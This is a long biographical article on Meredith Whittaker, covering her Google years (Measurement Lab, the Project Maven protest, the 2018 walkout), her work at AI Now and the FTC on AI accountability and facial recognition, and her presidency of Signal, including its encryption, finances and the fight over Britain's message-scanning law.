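# Meredith Whittaker: career and public views, from Google and the AI Now Institute to Signal

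## At Google, 2006 to 2019: internet measurement and employee protest

Meredith Whittaker is the president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the messaging app Signal. The app uses end-to-end encryption, so nobody except the sender and recipient can read a message, not even Signal. Reporters and legislators ask Whittaker about artificial intelligence because she watched the field grow during her thirteen years at Google and then became one of the industry's best-known critics. She helped lead Google's employee protests of 2018, co-founded the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, and advised the US Federal Trade Commission. In 2023 TIME named her among the hundred most influential people in AI.

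She studied rhetoric and English literature at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined Google in 2006 after finishing her degree. She started there in a temporary, entry-level technical support job. Six years later she was a program manager in Google's research division, and her main project was unrelated to AI.

### Measurement Lab

That project was Measurement Lab, or M-Lab, an open platform that measures internet performance and publishes the data. It grew out of conversations that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, began with network researchers in 2008. According to Measurement Lab's history, the researchers lacked well-connected servers in enough places to run large experiments, and they had trouble sharing big datasets. Policymakers and consumers had no public source of combined performance data. Google, the New America Foundation's Open Technology Institute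 and the PlanetLab Consortium, a network of research computers, launched M-Lab in Washington on 28 January 2009 with a group of academics. Rotman (2009) announced the launch the next day.

Whittaker's role in founding M-Lab is a little unclear. The AI Now Institute's biography calls her a co-founder, while M-Lab's history credits Cerf and the institutions and does not mention her. Her role in 2012 is clearer. *Scientifically Verifiable Broadband Policy* (Whittaker and Gideon, 2012), a talk at Harvard, introduced her as the manager of Google's involvement in M-Lab, working with academics, consumer advocates and national regulators.

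To run a test on the platform, the user presses a button on a web page or opens a program with the test built in, and M-Lab's software picks a nearby server with spare capacity. Measurement Lab's *NDT (Network Diagnostic Tool)* describes the most popular test, which sends a single stream of data from the user's device to the server and another back. The amount of data that gets through in a set time gives the upload and download speeds. The server also logs the round-trip time (how long a packet of data takes to reach the server and return) and signs of lost packets, and it tries to trace the route between the two machines.

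The location of the servers matters as much as the test. A household buys its connection from an access provider such as Comcast or Verizon, but much of what it wants to reach is on other networks. Long-haul carriers, known as transit providers, deliver that traffic to the access provider at an interconnection point. A speed test against a server inside the access provider's own network measures only the line to the house. M-Lab puts its servers in transit networks, so a test must cross at least one boundary between companies, as ordinary web traffic often does. Whittaker (2015) compared the boundary to a bridge and said that if it is too narrow, the width of the road on either side makes no difference.

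When a test ends, the user sees the result and M-Lab adds the same record to a public archive that anyone may reuse without conditions. The test software is also open source. Whittaker and Gideon said this openness lets regulators, companies and critics using the same data check one another's conclusions. By late 2012 the archive held more than 600 terabytes, and they listed Canada, Greece, the United States and the European Union as using M-Lab for official broadband studies.

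Whittaker had to defend that openness in the United States. In July 2012, Cerf (2012) warned researchers in *Urgent M-LAB issue at FCC* that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was considering a plan to replace M-Lab's servers with ones run by the internet providers, which would give those companies control over the measurement of their own services. Cerf asked for signatures on a joint letter of protest and named Whittaker as the person managing the effort. The FCC disputed the account. Meinrath (2012), who directed the Open Technology Institute, responded by publishing a document whose existence he said the agency had denied.

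### What the data could prove

*ISP Interconnection and its Impact on Consumer Internet Performance* (2014) best illustrates the use of Measurement Lab (M-Lab), whose researchers published it under collective authorship. Whittaker later wrote the plain-language account for a Google policy blog. For much of 2013, many Americans found popular services very slow, and the press reported a dispute between Netflix and Comcast, but nobody outside the companies could say where the fault lay.

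The researchers compared pairs of networks. In New York they had one server inside the transit provider Cogent, another inside its competitor Internap, and enough volunteers on four access providers to compare them. The table gives median download speeds during the evening peak, 7 to 11 pm, in January 2014. The FCC then defined broadband as at least 4 megabits per second (Mbps) and regarded 0.5 Mbps as the minimum for web browsing and email.

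| Customer's access provider | Through Cogent | Through Internap |
|---|---|---|
| Comcast | below 0.5 Mbps | above 4 Mbps |
| Verizon | below 0.5 Mbps | above 4 Mbps |
| Time Warner Cable | below 4 Mbps | above 4 Mbps |
| Cablevision | above 4 Mbps | above 4 Mbps |

Comcast's customers got good speeds through Internap, so a general fault in Comcast's network could not explain the slowdown. Cablevision's customers got good speeds through Cogent, which ruled out a general fault in Cogent's network too. The remaining explanation was the connections between Cogent and the three slow providers. The slowdown was worst in the evening, a sign that there was too much traffic for the available capacity. Similar patterns appeared in Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle, cities unlikely to share any equipment, and the researchers concluded that business relationships between the companies were the root cause.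 The New York slowdown ended in late February 2014, about nine months after it began.

They had not seen the contracts and could not say which company was at fault or whether anyone had acted deliberately.

An independent team, Sundaresan, Lee and colleagues, tested the reasoning behind the M-Lab method in a 2017 conference paper, *Challenges in Inferring Internet Congestion Using Throughput Measurements*. They pointed out that the method needs three assumptions: that no congestion arises inside a network, that the server's network connects directly to the customer's, and that all the links between the same two companies behave alike. They had no data to check the first. The second held for 82% of the test routes they could analyse from May 2015, but the share varied from 96% for Comcast to 39% for Cox and 6% for Windstream. The third held less well, as tests from one server in Atlanta to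 AT&T customers crossed fourteen different links, some in Washington and New York.

M-Lab's coverage was also limited. In early 2017 its servers could test between 0.4% and 9% of the connections between large US access providers and other networks. They could not test between 79% and 90% of the connections on the way to popular websites.

Sundaresan and colleagues said that they did not mean to overturn M-Lab's conclusions, and the evidence from New York remains fairly strong despite their criticism. A fall from ordinary broadband speeds to less than 0.5 Mbps is hard to explain without congestion, and Comcast and Verizon mostly did connect directly to the networks that hosted M-Lab's servers. The case for a national pattern is weaker, because the unaffected provider used for comparison in Dallas and Los Angeles was Cox, whose traffic often passed through a third network.

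M-Lab's tests are also run by people who choose to take them, a problem that no choice of servers can fix. *M-Lab*, a 2022 paper by Gill, Diot and colleagues, acknowledges that people tend to run a test when something is wrong. The number of tests jumped during the Facebook outage of October 2021, for example. By November 2021 the collection was growing by about 2.9 million tests a day, but a self-selected sample of any size cannot give a country's average speed. The test also cannot distinguish a failing line from a cheap subscription or a poor Wi-Fi signal. Volunteers run fewer tests at night, so comparisons between peak and quiet hours can rest on very few results. Sundaresan and colleagues found hours with fewer than twenty. M-Lab's own guidance, *Using M-Lab Data in Broadband Advocacy and Policy*, directs researchers to other sources if they need verified information about who ran the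 tests.

### Open Research and the surveillance business model

Whittaker founded Google's Open Research Group, which worked with academics and open-source developers outside the company. It studied network measurement, privacy, security and, increasingly, the social consequences of AI. She also controlled a budget, and a request for money prompted her doubts about AI.

Whittaker told TIME that around 2013 someone asked her to fund a machine-learning system to predict future genocides. She wanted to know how the system would define genocide, what examples it would learn from, and what would happen if its output contributed to a wrong decision. M-Lab's researchers had faced similar questions. They had to define a slowdown before they could count one, and they published the definition with the raw data so that others could dispute it. Genocide is far harder to define, and Whittaker feared that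 the data used to predict it would be sloppy.

The pitch came around the time Edward Snowden revealed how much internet data the US government was collecting from technology companies. Google was reorganising itself around machine learning, buying the AI company DeepMind and retraining its engineers. Whittaker began reading about AI and concluded that it depended on quantities of data and computing power that only the richest companies had.

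Whittaker attributes that wealth to what she calls the surveillance business model, in which companies earn money by collecting data about people, chiefly to sell targeted advertising. She argues that advertising rewards companies for gathering as much data about their users as they can. Storing and sorting the data takes enormous computing facilities, and the profits pay for more of them. When machine learning turned out to improve with more data and computing power, the companies that had won the advertising market already owned both. In her telling, they could then sell the result as "intelligence" in any market they liked. In a Slate interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she described AI as statistical systems that make predictions from large amounts of data, and said that the big companies had gathered theirs through surveillance or something close to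 it.

Whittaker's argument is persuasive about who could afford to build AI, but less so about where the training data comes from. TIME's list of what companies feed to recent systems includes published books, Wikipedia edits and restaurant reviews scraped from the open web, which a company can copy without an advertising business. Her point still holds for the computers needed to process them.

### Project Maven

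The first large protest that Whittaker helped to lead at Google was against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Google was under contract to develop image-recognition software to analyse footage from military drones, and employees feared that the armed forces would go on to use it to improve drone strikes. Whittaker wrote a letter of protest, the same method used in the FCC campaign. Employees circulated it in spring 2018, and more than 3,000 of them signed it.

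Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. The employees had stopped a renewal, though the existing contract ran its course. Whittaker tweeted that she was "incredibly happy about this decision", according to the technology publisher Packt. Google also published AI principles in June 2018 that ruled out work on weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025.

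Whittaker also signed a petition against Project Dragonfly, a search engine that Google was reportedly building to comply with Chinese censorship. By autumn 2018, some Google staff had experience in organising and had achieved one clear success.

### The walkout of November 2018

In late October 2018, the New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, a $90 million exit package after he was accused of sexual misconduct. Within days, more than 200 employees were planning a protest, according to *Google Workers Are Planning a Walkout this Week. Here’s What They’re Protesting* (Dobush, 2018). Whittaker was one of seven core organisers. When Kawasaki asked her years later how the protest started, she attributed it to indignation.

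On 1 November, at 11:10 a.m. local time, employees walked out of their offices. The organisers counted 20,000 people in 50 offices, according to Engadget's *Google Walkout protest included 20,000 participants Friday* (2018). Whittaker saw the Rubin payment as one case among thousands. Refinery29 (2018) reported that she told the crowd in New York that the newspaper had printed only "a small sampling" of the stories they all had.

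The organisers set out five demands in an essay for the magazine The Cut:

- an end to forced arbitration in cases of harassment and discrimination (a contract term that sends such disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court), and the right to bring a colleague to meetings with human resources
- an end to inequality in pay and opportunity, with published data on pay and promotion by gender, race and ethnicity
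- a public report on sexual harassment at Google, including the number of claims and the value of any exit packages
- a uniform process for reporting misconduct safely and anonymously, open to contractors as well as employees
- a chief diversity officer who answers directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board

Some later accounts include Google's military work among the causes of the walkout. Staff were thinking about it, but none of the five demands concerns it.

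Before the walkout, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that he understood their anger and, as Fortune (2018) reported, planned to review the demands with his leadership team the following Monday. A week after the walkout, Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and promised more detailed reporting on its investigations and better support for people who came forward. In February 2019 it agreed to drop forced arbitration for all its employees' disputes with the company. It did not put an employee on the board or change the diversity officer's reporting line, and contractors gained much less than employees did. The organisers won most of the first demand and parts of the third and fourth, so TIME's later summary, that Google acceded to the protesters' demands, overstates Google's concessions.

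### The ethics council and Whittaker's departure

In late March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who had opposed legal protections for gay and transgender people. Whittaker joined the employees who called on Google to remove James. Google disbanded the council on 4 April.

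On 22 April, Kowitt (2019) reported on an internal open letter in which Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, another organiser of the walkout, accused Google of retaliating against them. According to an excerpt that the AI Now Institute published, Whittaker said that once the council was gone, Google told her that her role would be "changed dramatically" and that to stay, she would have to "abandon" her work on AI ethics and her position at AI Now.

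Google denied retaliating. "We prohibit retaliation in the workplace", the company said in a statement that Packt quoted, adding that employees had several channels for complaints. Google did not explain in the statement why Whittaker's job had to change. The timing supports her claim, since by her account the change came straight after a campaign that had embarrassed the company, but it does not prove motive, because a company may reorganise a research group for other reasons. Fellow organisers demanded that Google unblock a transfer she had sought and fund her work as before. They also called on Larry Page, then chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, to step in and meet the remaining walkout demands.

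Whittaker left Google in July 2019, though some biographical summaries give the year as 2018. SiliconANGLE's *Google employee involved with walkout protest leaves the company* (2019) reported her departure on 16 July, and *Organizer Of Google Sexual Harassment Walkout Leaves The Company* (2019) noted Google's confirmation the same day. Stapleton had already left. Three of the seven people who had organised the walkout eight months earlier still worked at Google.

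## AI Now, research and government advice, 2016 to 2022

Whittaker began advising on AI policy while still at Google. In May 2016 the Obama White House announced four public workshops on AI, the last of them in New York on 7 July with New York University (NYU) as co-host. That workshop had support from Microsoft Research and Whittaker's group, Google Open Research, according to Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016).

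Whittaker chaired the New York event, called AI Now, with Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts attended a closed workshop during the day and a free public session in the evening. They discussed how AI might affect inequality, health, labour and ethics over the next five to ten years. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) reports that Crawford told the audience the underlying questions were who would benefit from AI, who would decide how it worked and who would face the risks.

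A report followed in September. Boing Boing (2016) highlighted its proposals to give marginalised people a part in overseeing AI and to amend two US laws, on computer fraud and copyright, so that neither could block outsiders from auditing AI systems. Participants had also noted that only a handful of large organisations could afford to create and train AI, and Whittaker based a paper on that point five years later.

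### An institute at New York University

NYU launched the AI Now Institute on 15 November 2017. Whittaker dates its founding to 2016, the year of the symposium, but the institute gives 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* named six NYU schools and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as partners. The advisory board included a California Supreme Court justice, the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Crawford and Whittaker joined the faculty of NYU's engineering school.

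Whittaker and Crawford also kept their company jobs. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) lists Whittaker's affiliations as Google Open Research, NYU and AI Now, and Crawford's as Microsoft Research, NYU and AI Now. For about twenty months, Whittaker worked for one of the largest AI companies while helping to run an institute that studied the industry. She still spoke out about Google, but if her account of the 2019 dispute is right, the arrangement gave the company leverage over her.

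Foundations paid for much of the AI Now Institute's work. It was a MacArthur Foundation grantee in 2019, and InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, also lists the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation as funders. The institute says it currently takes no money from corporate donors, but that statement does not cover its early years, and the symposium it grew out of had corporate support.

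### Impact assessments and the diversity report

Whittaker co-wrote a framework for algorithmic impact assessments, which AI Now published in 2018. It resembles the environmental review a government carries out before building a road. An agency that wants to use an automated system examines the likely effects and invites public comment before committing to it. If the agency goes ahead, it keeps monitoring the results.

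*Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2019) gives an example of what can happen without such a review. Arkansas used an automated system to decide how much home care chronically ill Medicaid patients would receive. An error left many of them with far too little, and some could not eat when they were hungry or turn over to prevent bedsores. The error came to light only because Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and audited the system.

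Whittaker told Congress that Canada had adopted the framework, citing its Treasury Board's directive on automated decisions. She wanted private companies to carry out the same assessments. She also asked lawmakers to make vendors waive trade-secrecy claims, because an agency cannot assess software that its vendor keeps secret.

*Discriminating Systems*, which Sarah Myers West, Whittaker and Crawford published in April 2019, was the result of a year-long study of diversity in the AI industry. Whittaker gave these figures to Congress two months later:

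| Company | Women among research staff | Black employees | Latino employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Facebook | 15% | 4% | 6% |
| Microsoft | not given | 4% | 6% |

More than 80% of AI professors were men, and women made up 18% of authors at leading AI conferences. The researcher Timnit Gebru had counted six Black people among the 8,500 attending the field's main conference in 2016.

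The numbers came from company reports, journalists and a survey of AI talent. They are fairly good evidence of the imbalance between men and women. The figures on race are less informative about AI because they cover each company's whole workforce, not just the people who work on AI.

The three researchers also linked who AI companies employ to how their products fail. Whittaker argued that when AI systems fail, they usually harm the groups missing from the companies that build them. But another AI Now study, led by Rashida Richardson, points to biased data as a different cause. It found at least nine places where police forces used or developed crime-prediction tools with data from periods of corrupt, racially biased or unlawful policing. A tool built on those records would have inherited their bias, whoever built it. Whittaker answered that the vendors lacked the experience to recognise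 the problem. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the products of more and less diverse teams, which can't be done with staffing figures alone.

### Whistleblowers and the House science committee

Whittaker testified to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 26 June 2019, about three weeks before she left Google. The other witnesses were Jack Clark of OpenAI, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*.

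She told the committee that making an algorithm fairer does little when the people using it want a harsh result. Her example was software that US immigration authorities had used since 2013 to help decide whether to detain migrants or release them on bond. Officials had adjusted it several times to restrain overly punitive agents. In 2017 they changed it so that it could only recommend detention. That year they detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, over three times as many as the year before. The software cannot account for the whole increase, since immigration policy also changed that year, but the episode shows how easily an agency can undo a technical safeguard.

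Whittaker also criticised Google, her own employer. She said it had promised not to build technology that violated human rights, yet had kept working on Project Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China, without explaining how the project fitted that promise. She thought company ethics codes were no substitute for rules that outsiders could enforce.

Whittaker asked Congress for stronger protection for whistleblowers and for employees who refuse work on grounds of conscience. She argued that companies treat basic facts about their AI systems as confidential, and even their engineers may not know where a customer will use what they build, so regulators learn about many harmful projects only when an employee speaks out. She had a personal stake in this, having accused Google of retaliation two months earlier. She also wanted companies to name the AI systems and vendors involved in decisions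 about consumers.

*House Science Committee Explores the Ethical and Social Implications of AI* (Anderson, 2019) reported that the committee's chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, was sympathetic and called for attention to ethics at every stage of AI research. A bill already before the House, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, would have made large companies assess the effects of their automated systems, but Congress did not pass it.

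### Facial recognition, January 2020

On 15 January 2020 Whittaker testified before the House Committee on Oversight and Reform at its third hearing on facial recognition. Researchers had shown by then that many commercial systems made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. Whittaker accepted those findings but thought that improving accuracy was not enough. In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2020), she pointed out that employers, landlords and police usually choose the technology, while the people it identifies have little say. A more accurate system would give those institutions more control over the people it identifies. IBM, for instance, had used New York police footage to train software that let officers search for people by skin tone, and fewer errors would make such searches more effective.

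Her doubts about audits began with how they work. An auditor runs the software on a standard set of photographs and counts the errors, so the score depends on whose faces are in the set. One influential collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, held more than 13,000 news images from 2002 to 2004. About 77% showed men and 81% showed people with light skin. Software could score well on it while often failing on women and people with darker skin.

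A more varied collection would fix part of this, but gathering the faces raises ethical concerns. Whittaker cited press reports that Google had offered homeless people with darker skin $5 for their face data. Even a good test doesn't show how a buyer will use the system. She feared "checkbox certification", in which a vendor passes a narrow test and then presents its product as safe for any purpose. She called audits a step in the right direction, but wanted governments and companies to stop using facial recognition in sensitive settings until researchers had studied the risks and lawmakers had passed adequate rules.

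Other witnesses had more faith in testing. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, told the committee that newer algorithms were more accurate than older ones, according to ITIF's *Facial Surveillance Draws Bipartisan Concern in Congress* (2020). ITIF had made a fuller case to the same committee the previous May, disputing an ACLU test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police photographs.

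The dispute was about how similar two faces must be for facial recognition software to count them as a match, a threshold the operator sets. The ACLU had used 80%, while Amazon recommended 99% for police work. ITIF (2019) quoted an Amazon executive who said the higher threshold would have cut the error rate from 5% to zero. ITIF added that people are often worse than computers at recognising faces, especially those of another race, so a good system could make policing less biased.

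The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that tests facial recognition software, had just studied 189 algorithms and found that the accuracy of some varied by race and sex. Parker, an industry witness, viewed the results favorably, and ID Tech Wire quoted him as saying that the technology "performs far better across racial groups than is widely reported".

Castro and Parker were right that testing reduces some harm. Without it, nobody could have measured the bias, and buyers could not tell a good algorithm from a bad one. But a recommended threshold protects people only if the police use it. In her testimony, Whittaker described a Florida man, Willie Allen Lynch, whom police identified from a match that the software rated as very doubtful. His lawyers did not learn of the match or its low score at trial. Testing was also voluntary. In a transcript published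 by Congressional Dish (2020), Whittaker noted that Amazon had not submitted its software to NIST because, the company said, it could not adapt the software to the test. Her case for a halt is strongest for police and landlords, who can do serious damage with a single match and face little scrutiny, and weaker for uses that people can freely refuse.

The committee's Democratic chair, Carolyn Maloney, and its senior Republican, Jim Jordan, wanted to write legislation together, Identity Week reported. Jordan was mainly worried about government surveillance and mentioned the Baltimore police's use of facial recognition to monitor protesters, according to IAPP's *Lawmakers (continue to) grapple with how to regulate facial recognition*. Congress had still not enacted a halt when Whittaker moved to Signal in September 2022.

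### "The Steep Cost of Capture"

By 2021 Whittaker was the Minderoo Research Professor at NYU and AI Now's faculty director. She turned from particular uses of AI to the people who study it. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, a six-page essay in the magazine *Interactions*, argued that technology companies had gained a hold over academic research. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. The celebrated advances in AI since about 2012 came mainly from more data and computing power, with no fundamental breakthrough in technique.
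2. A few large companies control that data and computing power.
3. Universities that want to work on modern AI therefore depend on those companies.
4. The companies can use this dependence to influence what researchers study and to sideline their critics, which leaves the public and policymakers poorly informed.

She supported the last step with a comparison to the Cold War, when the US military funded much of American science, influenced what scientists worked on and punished some who dissented. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists her modern evidence, including company-sponsored doctoral programmes, company offices on campus and a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation to define "fairness". It also warns that her phrase "Republican apparatchiks" might invite charges of partisanship.

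The first step is partly right. Whittaker's main example was AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) points out that its creators believed faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve it. But the creators included graduate students who built their own hardware from graphics chips and beat models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Scale mattered, and in 2012 a university team could still afford it. A major advance in technique also came in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

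Evidence for the second step has grown since Whittaker wrote. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported that Harvard had bought 384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available, and that Princeton planned to buy 300 and the University of Texas at Austin 600. Meta was aiming for 350,000 graphics chips, according to ITPro Today, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. Stanford HAI concluded that no university in the world could build a frontier system to match industry's.

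Universities depend on the companies more for some kinds of research than for others. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in the topics that need the most computing power, especially large general-purpose models. That fits Whittaker's account, though the study shows only a correlation. Research into the harms of AI is often much cheaper. The ACLU needed only access to Amazon's commercial service to run its test on members of Congress. Such critics still depend on companies for access, which a company can refuse, and Amazon's software was never tested in NIST's study.

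The fourth step has the least support. Companies plainly have the means to influence academics, but proving that they have changed what academics conclude would require comparing company-funded and independent work on the same questions. Whittaker relied on history and individual cases. The best-known case, Gebru's, concerns a company's own laboratory. Google dismissed her in late 2020 after she criticised its work on large language models, though the company described her departure as a resignation. A year later she founded an independent institute with $3.7 million from foundations, so critics could find other funding, though on a small scale. The Cold War comparison is also inexact, because technology companies compete with one another and a researcher who takes money from one can still investigate another.

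The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* cites Whittaker's essay among warnings about corporate influence on research, but also notes that universities benefit from powerful free software that companies develop. *Capital and CHI* (2025) applies the essay's idea of capture to the study of how people use computers. AI Now restated the argument in a 2025 report, and Whittaker returned to it in later papers on "open" AI.

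As a remedy, Stanford HAI wants governments to keep investing in public-sector AI so that academics can catch up. Whittaker was suspicious of such plans. When a national commission that included many technology executives proposed to "democratise" access to AI research, she saw the plan as another public programme that served private power.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer-protection law. Its chair, Lina Khan, had become known for criticizing the market power of large technology companies. On 19 November 2021, Khan announced Whittaker's appointment as her senior adviser on AI, two weeks after the trade press reported it. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, both from AI Now, also became senior advisers on AI. The FTC said they would join an informal AI Strategy Group and work with the agency's technologists and policy staff.

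The public record of what Whittaker then did is short. Neither the announcement nor the biographies she has used since credit her with a particular investigation, rule or lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) had described the appointments as a likely sign of more regulatory attention to technologies such as facial recognition. Laura Riposo VanDruff, a lawyer at Kelley Drye, had thought Whittaker's effect on policy and enforcement could become Khan's "privacy legacy" (Kelley Drye, 2021).

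Capacity's *Google faces dual Washington challenge as activist joins FTC* (2021) presented her in its headline as an opponent of the company. The natural objection to her appointment is that a regulator has to treat the firms it oversees fairly, and Whittaker had been in open conflict with one of them. The objection is weaker because her post was advisory and the commissioners make the agency's decisions. The appointments also raised a question about the advisers' range of views, since three of the four technology advisers whom Khan announced that day came from the same institute, and Whittaker and Myers West had written together.

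Whittaker's term was over by early September 2022. Signal named her as its president on 6 September, and she started six days later.

AI Now had left the university by then. It has operated independently since mid-2022, with the nonprofit Aspiration as its fiscal sponsor, providing its legal and financial structure. Kak and Myers West are its co-executive directors. Whittaker is its chief adviser, and her AI Now Institute profile lists a contribution as recent as February 2026.

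## President of Signal, 2022 to 2026

Whittaker had been on Signal's board since 2020 when she took the new post of president on 12 September 2022. In *A Message from Signal's New President* (2022), she said her priorities were strategy, financial stability and public communications, and that she would work with Signal's chief executive.

Whittaker is president of Signal Messenger, the company that runs the app, and a director of the Signal Technology Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the company. Some press reports have wrongly called her the chief executive. Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who founded Signal, held that job until February 2022, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation*. Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, then took over, and the filing for 2024 still lists him as chief executive. He is also president of the foundation.

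### How the app keeps messages private

Each phone with Signal installed creates secret keys, which are very large random numbers, and shares a matching set of public keys. The sender's app combines its own secret key with the recipient's public key to calculate a shared secret. The recipient's app gets the same result from its own secret key and the sender's public key, but nobody can feasibly work it out from the public keys alone. The apps use this shared secret to encrypt the conversation, with a new key for every message, so someone who steals one key can read very little.

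Signal's servers only relay encrypted messages. Whittaker and Lund (2023) explain in *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* that the servers queue each message until the recipient's phone collects it, then delete it. Signal can't read the messages because the keys stay on users' devices.

A messaging service can also learn a lot from metadata, such as who talks to whom and when. Signal encrypts profile names and photos, and it matches users with their friends inside a sealed-off part of a server's processor, so its staff never see anyone's address book. The matching once needed nearly 600 servers and cost more than $2 million a year, until better algorithms and hardware reduced it to about ten servers. WhatsApp uses Signal's encryption, but Whittaker has criticised it for collecting metadata that its owner, Meta, could combine with Facebook data.

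Signal's encryption does not protect a message from the people who receive it. In March 2025, senior US officials mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, to a Signal group where they were planning air strikes on Yemen. As a member of the group, Goldberg could read the messages without breaking the encryption. The story was also good publicity for Signal, and the analytics firm Appfigures estimated that US downloads rose about 45% above their recent average.

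Signal collects no analytics on how people use the app, so estimates of its size are rough. The BBC reported between 40 and 70 million users in October 2026. Fortune had reported 125 million downloads in July 2023, but that includes people who tried the app and stopped using it. WhatsApp had 2 billion users at the time.

### Who pays for Signal

Signal carries no advertising and sells no data. Whittaker presents it as an alternative to the surveillance business model, and she published its costs partly to show how much such an alternative needs. These were the main yearly costs in November 2023, as Whittaker and Lund gave them:

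| Cost | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Staff (about 50 people) | 19 |
| Registration messages | 6 |
| Servers | 2.9 |
| Bandwidth | 2.8 |
| Temporary storage of messages and files | 1.3 |
| Other services | 0.7 |

Registration is expensive for Signal, which texts or calls each new user with a code to check their phone number and help keep out spam accounts. Whittaker and Lund believe phone companies raised their prices for these messages as people stopped texting each other. Some network operators also share revenue with fraudsters who request codes in bulk, and Signal pays for those codes too.

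Whittaker and Lund expected Signal to need about $50 million a year by 2025. In 2024 it spent $38.0 million and took in $29.4 million, according to the tax filing that the data site Siviq reproduces. Contributions came to $21.8 million, or 57% of spending. At the end of the year Signal had about $27 million in cash and investments, enough to cover an annual deficit of $8.6 million, as in 2024, for roughly three years.

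Signal's largest debt was $33.8 million in loans from officers or directors. The loans almost certainly came from Acton, since Whittaker and Lund name him as the source of Signal's initial loan. The Signal Foundation says he put in $50 million when it started in 2018. The debt grew during 2024 by exactly the year's interest, so Signal seems to have repaid none of it. The debt was larger than Signal's total assets.

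Whittaker wants small donors to cover as much of the budget as possible, so that Signal answers to the people who use it and doesn't depend on one source of money. The contributions figure doesn't show how much they cover, because it combines gifts of every size. Acton is the foundation's only member, so he alone can elect directors, and he can also remove them. The board has no investors demanding growth, as Whittaker and Lund say, but users have no vote on it either. One of the directors is Amba Kak, who worked with Whittaker at AI Now and the FTC.

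Signal also relies on the companies Whittaker criticises. In 2024 it paid Amazon, Google and Microsoft a combined $5.7 million for cloud hosting. Encryption stops these companies from reading messages, but they could still raise prices or cut off service. Whittaker and Lund acknowledge that Signal can't afford its own worldwide network and call this a sign of how concentrated the industry is.

Pay is Signal's biggest expense. Whittaker received about $795,000 in 2024, including benefits, and the head of engineering about $749,000. Whittaker and Lund say Signal tries to pay wages close to the industry's because it competes with large technology companies for experienced staff.

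### Message-scanning laws

Whittaker's first big political fight as president was over Britain's Online Safety Bill. The bill would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a messaging service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material. An encrypted service can't search messages on its servers, so it would have to search them on the user's phone, a method called client-side scanning. Before the app encrypts a picture, software compares it with a database of known abuse images and reports any match.

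Supporters point out that abusers share images in private messages, and a company that can't see the images can't report them. A report can lead police to an offender or to a child who is still in danger. If the software looks only for images that investigators have already identified, nobody needs to read the rest of a user's messages.

In CyberScoop's interview *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker*, published before the bill's final vote, Whittaker replied that most child abuse is committed within families or by adults in positions of authority, and that blaming technology lets people avoid facing this. She may well be right about where abuse happens, but her reply doesn't rebut the case for scanning, because people can share pictures of that abuse online, which can help identify the abuser.

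Her objection to the scanning system itself is stronger. Users couldn't check what was in the database, and a later government could add other material to it. She gave the example of a Nebraska mother charged with helping her daughter get an abortion, partly on the evidence of Facebook messages. Detectives got the messages with a search warrant, so the case didn't involve scanning, but it shows how private messages can become evidence when the law changes.

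Whittaker told a Fortune conference in July 2023 that a back door only "the good guys" could use was "mathematically impossible". That is a fair description of a secret way to decrypt messages, since anyone who found it could use it. It fits client-side scanning less well, because software can check a picture before the app encrypts it. This doesn't weaken the encryption, but the message is no longer private by the time it is encrypted.

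Whittaker said Signal would refuse and leave the country if Britain ordered it to scan messages. A month earlier, she had told The Wire that Signal would shut down rather than break its privacy promise. WhatsApp also threatened to leave. Whittaker accepted WhatsApp's owner, Meta, as an ally on this issue but kept criticising how it collects data.

Parliament passed the bill in September 2023 with the scanning power intact, and it became law the next month. A minister had assured the House of Lords that Ofcom would order scanning only where technically feasible, and the law required the tools to meet accuracy standards first. Ofcom began consulting on those standards in December 2024. Signal stayed in Britain. Whittaker and the other critics had won a delay and an assurance, but a future government could still try to use the power.

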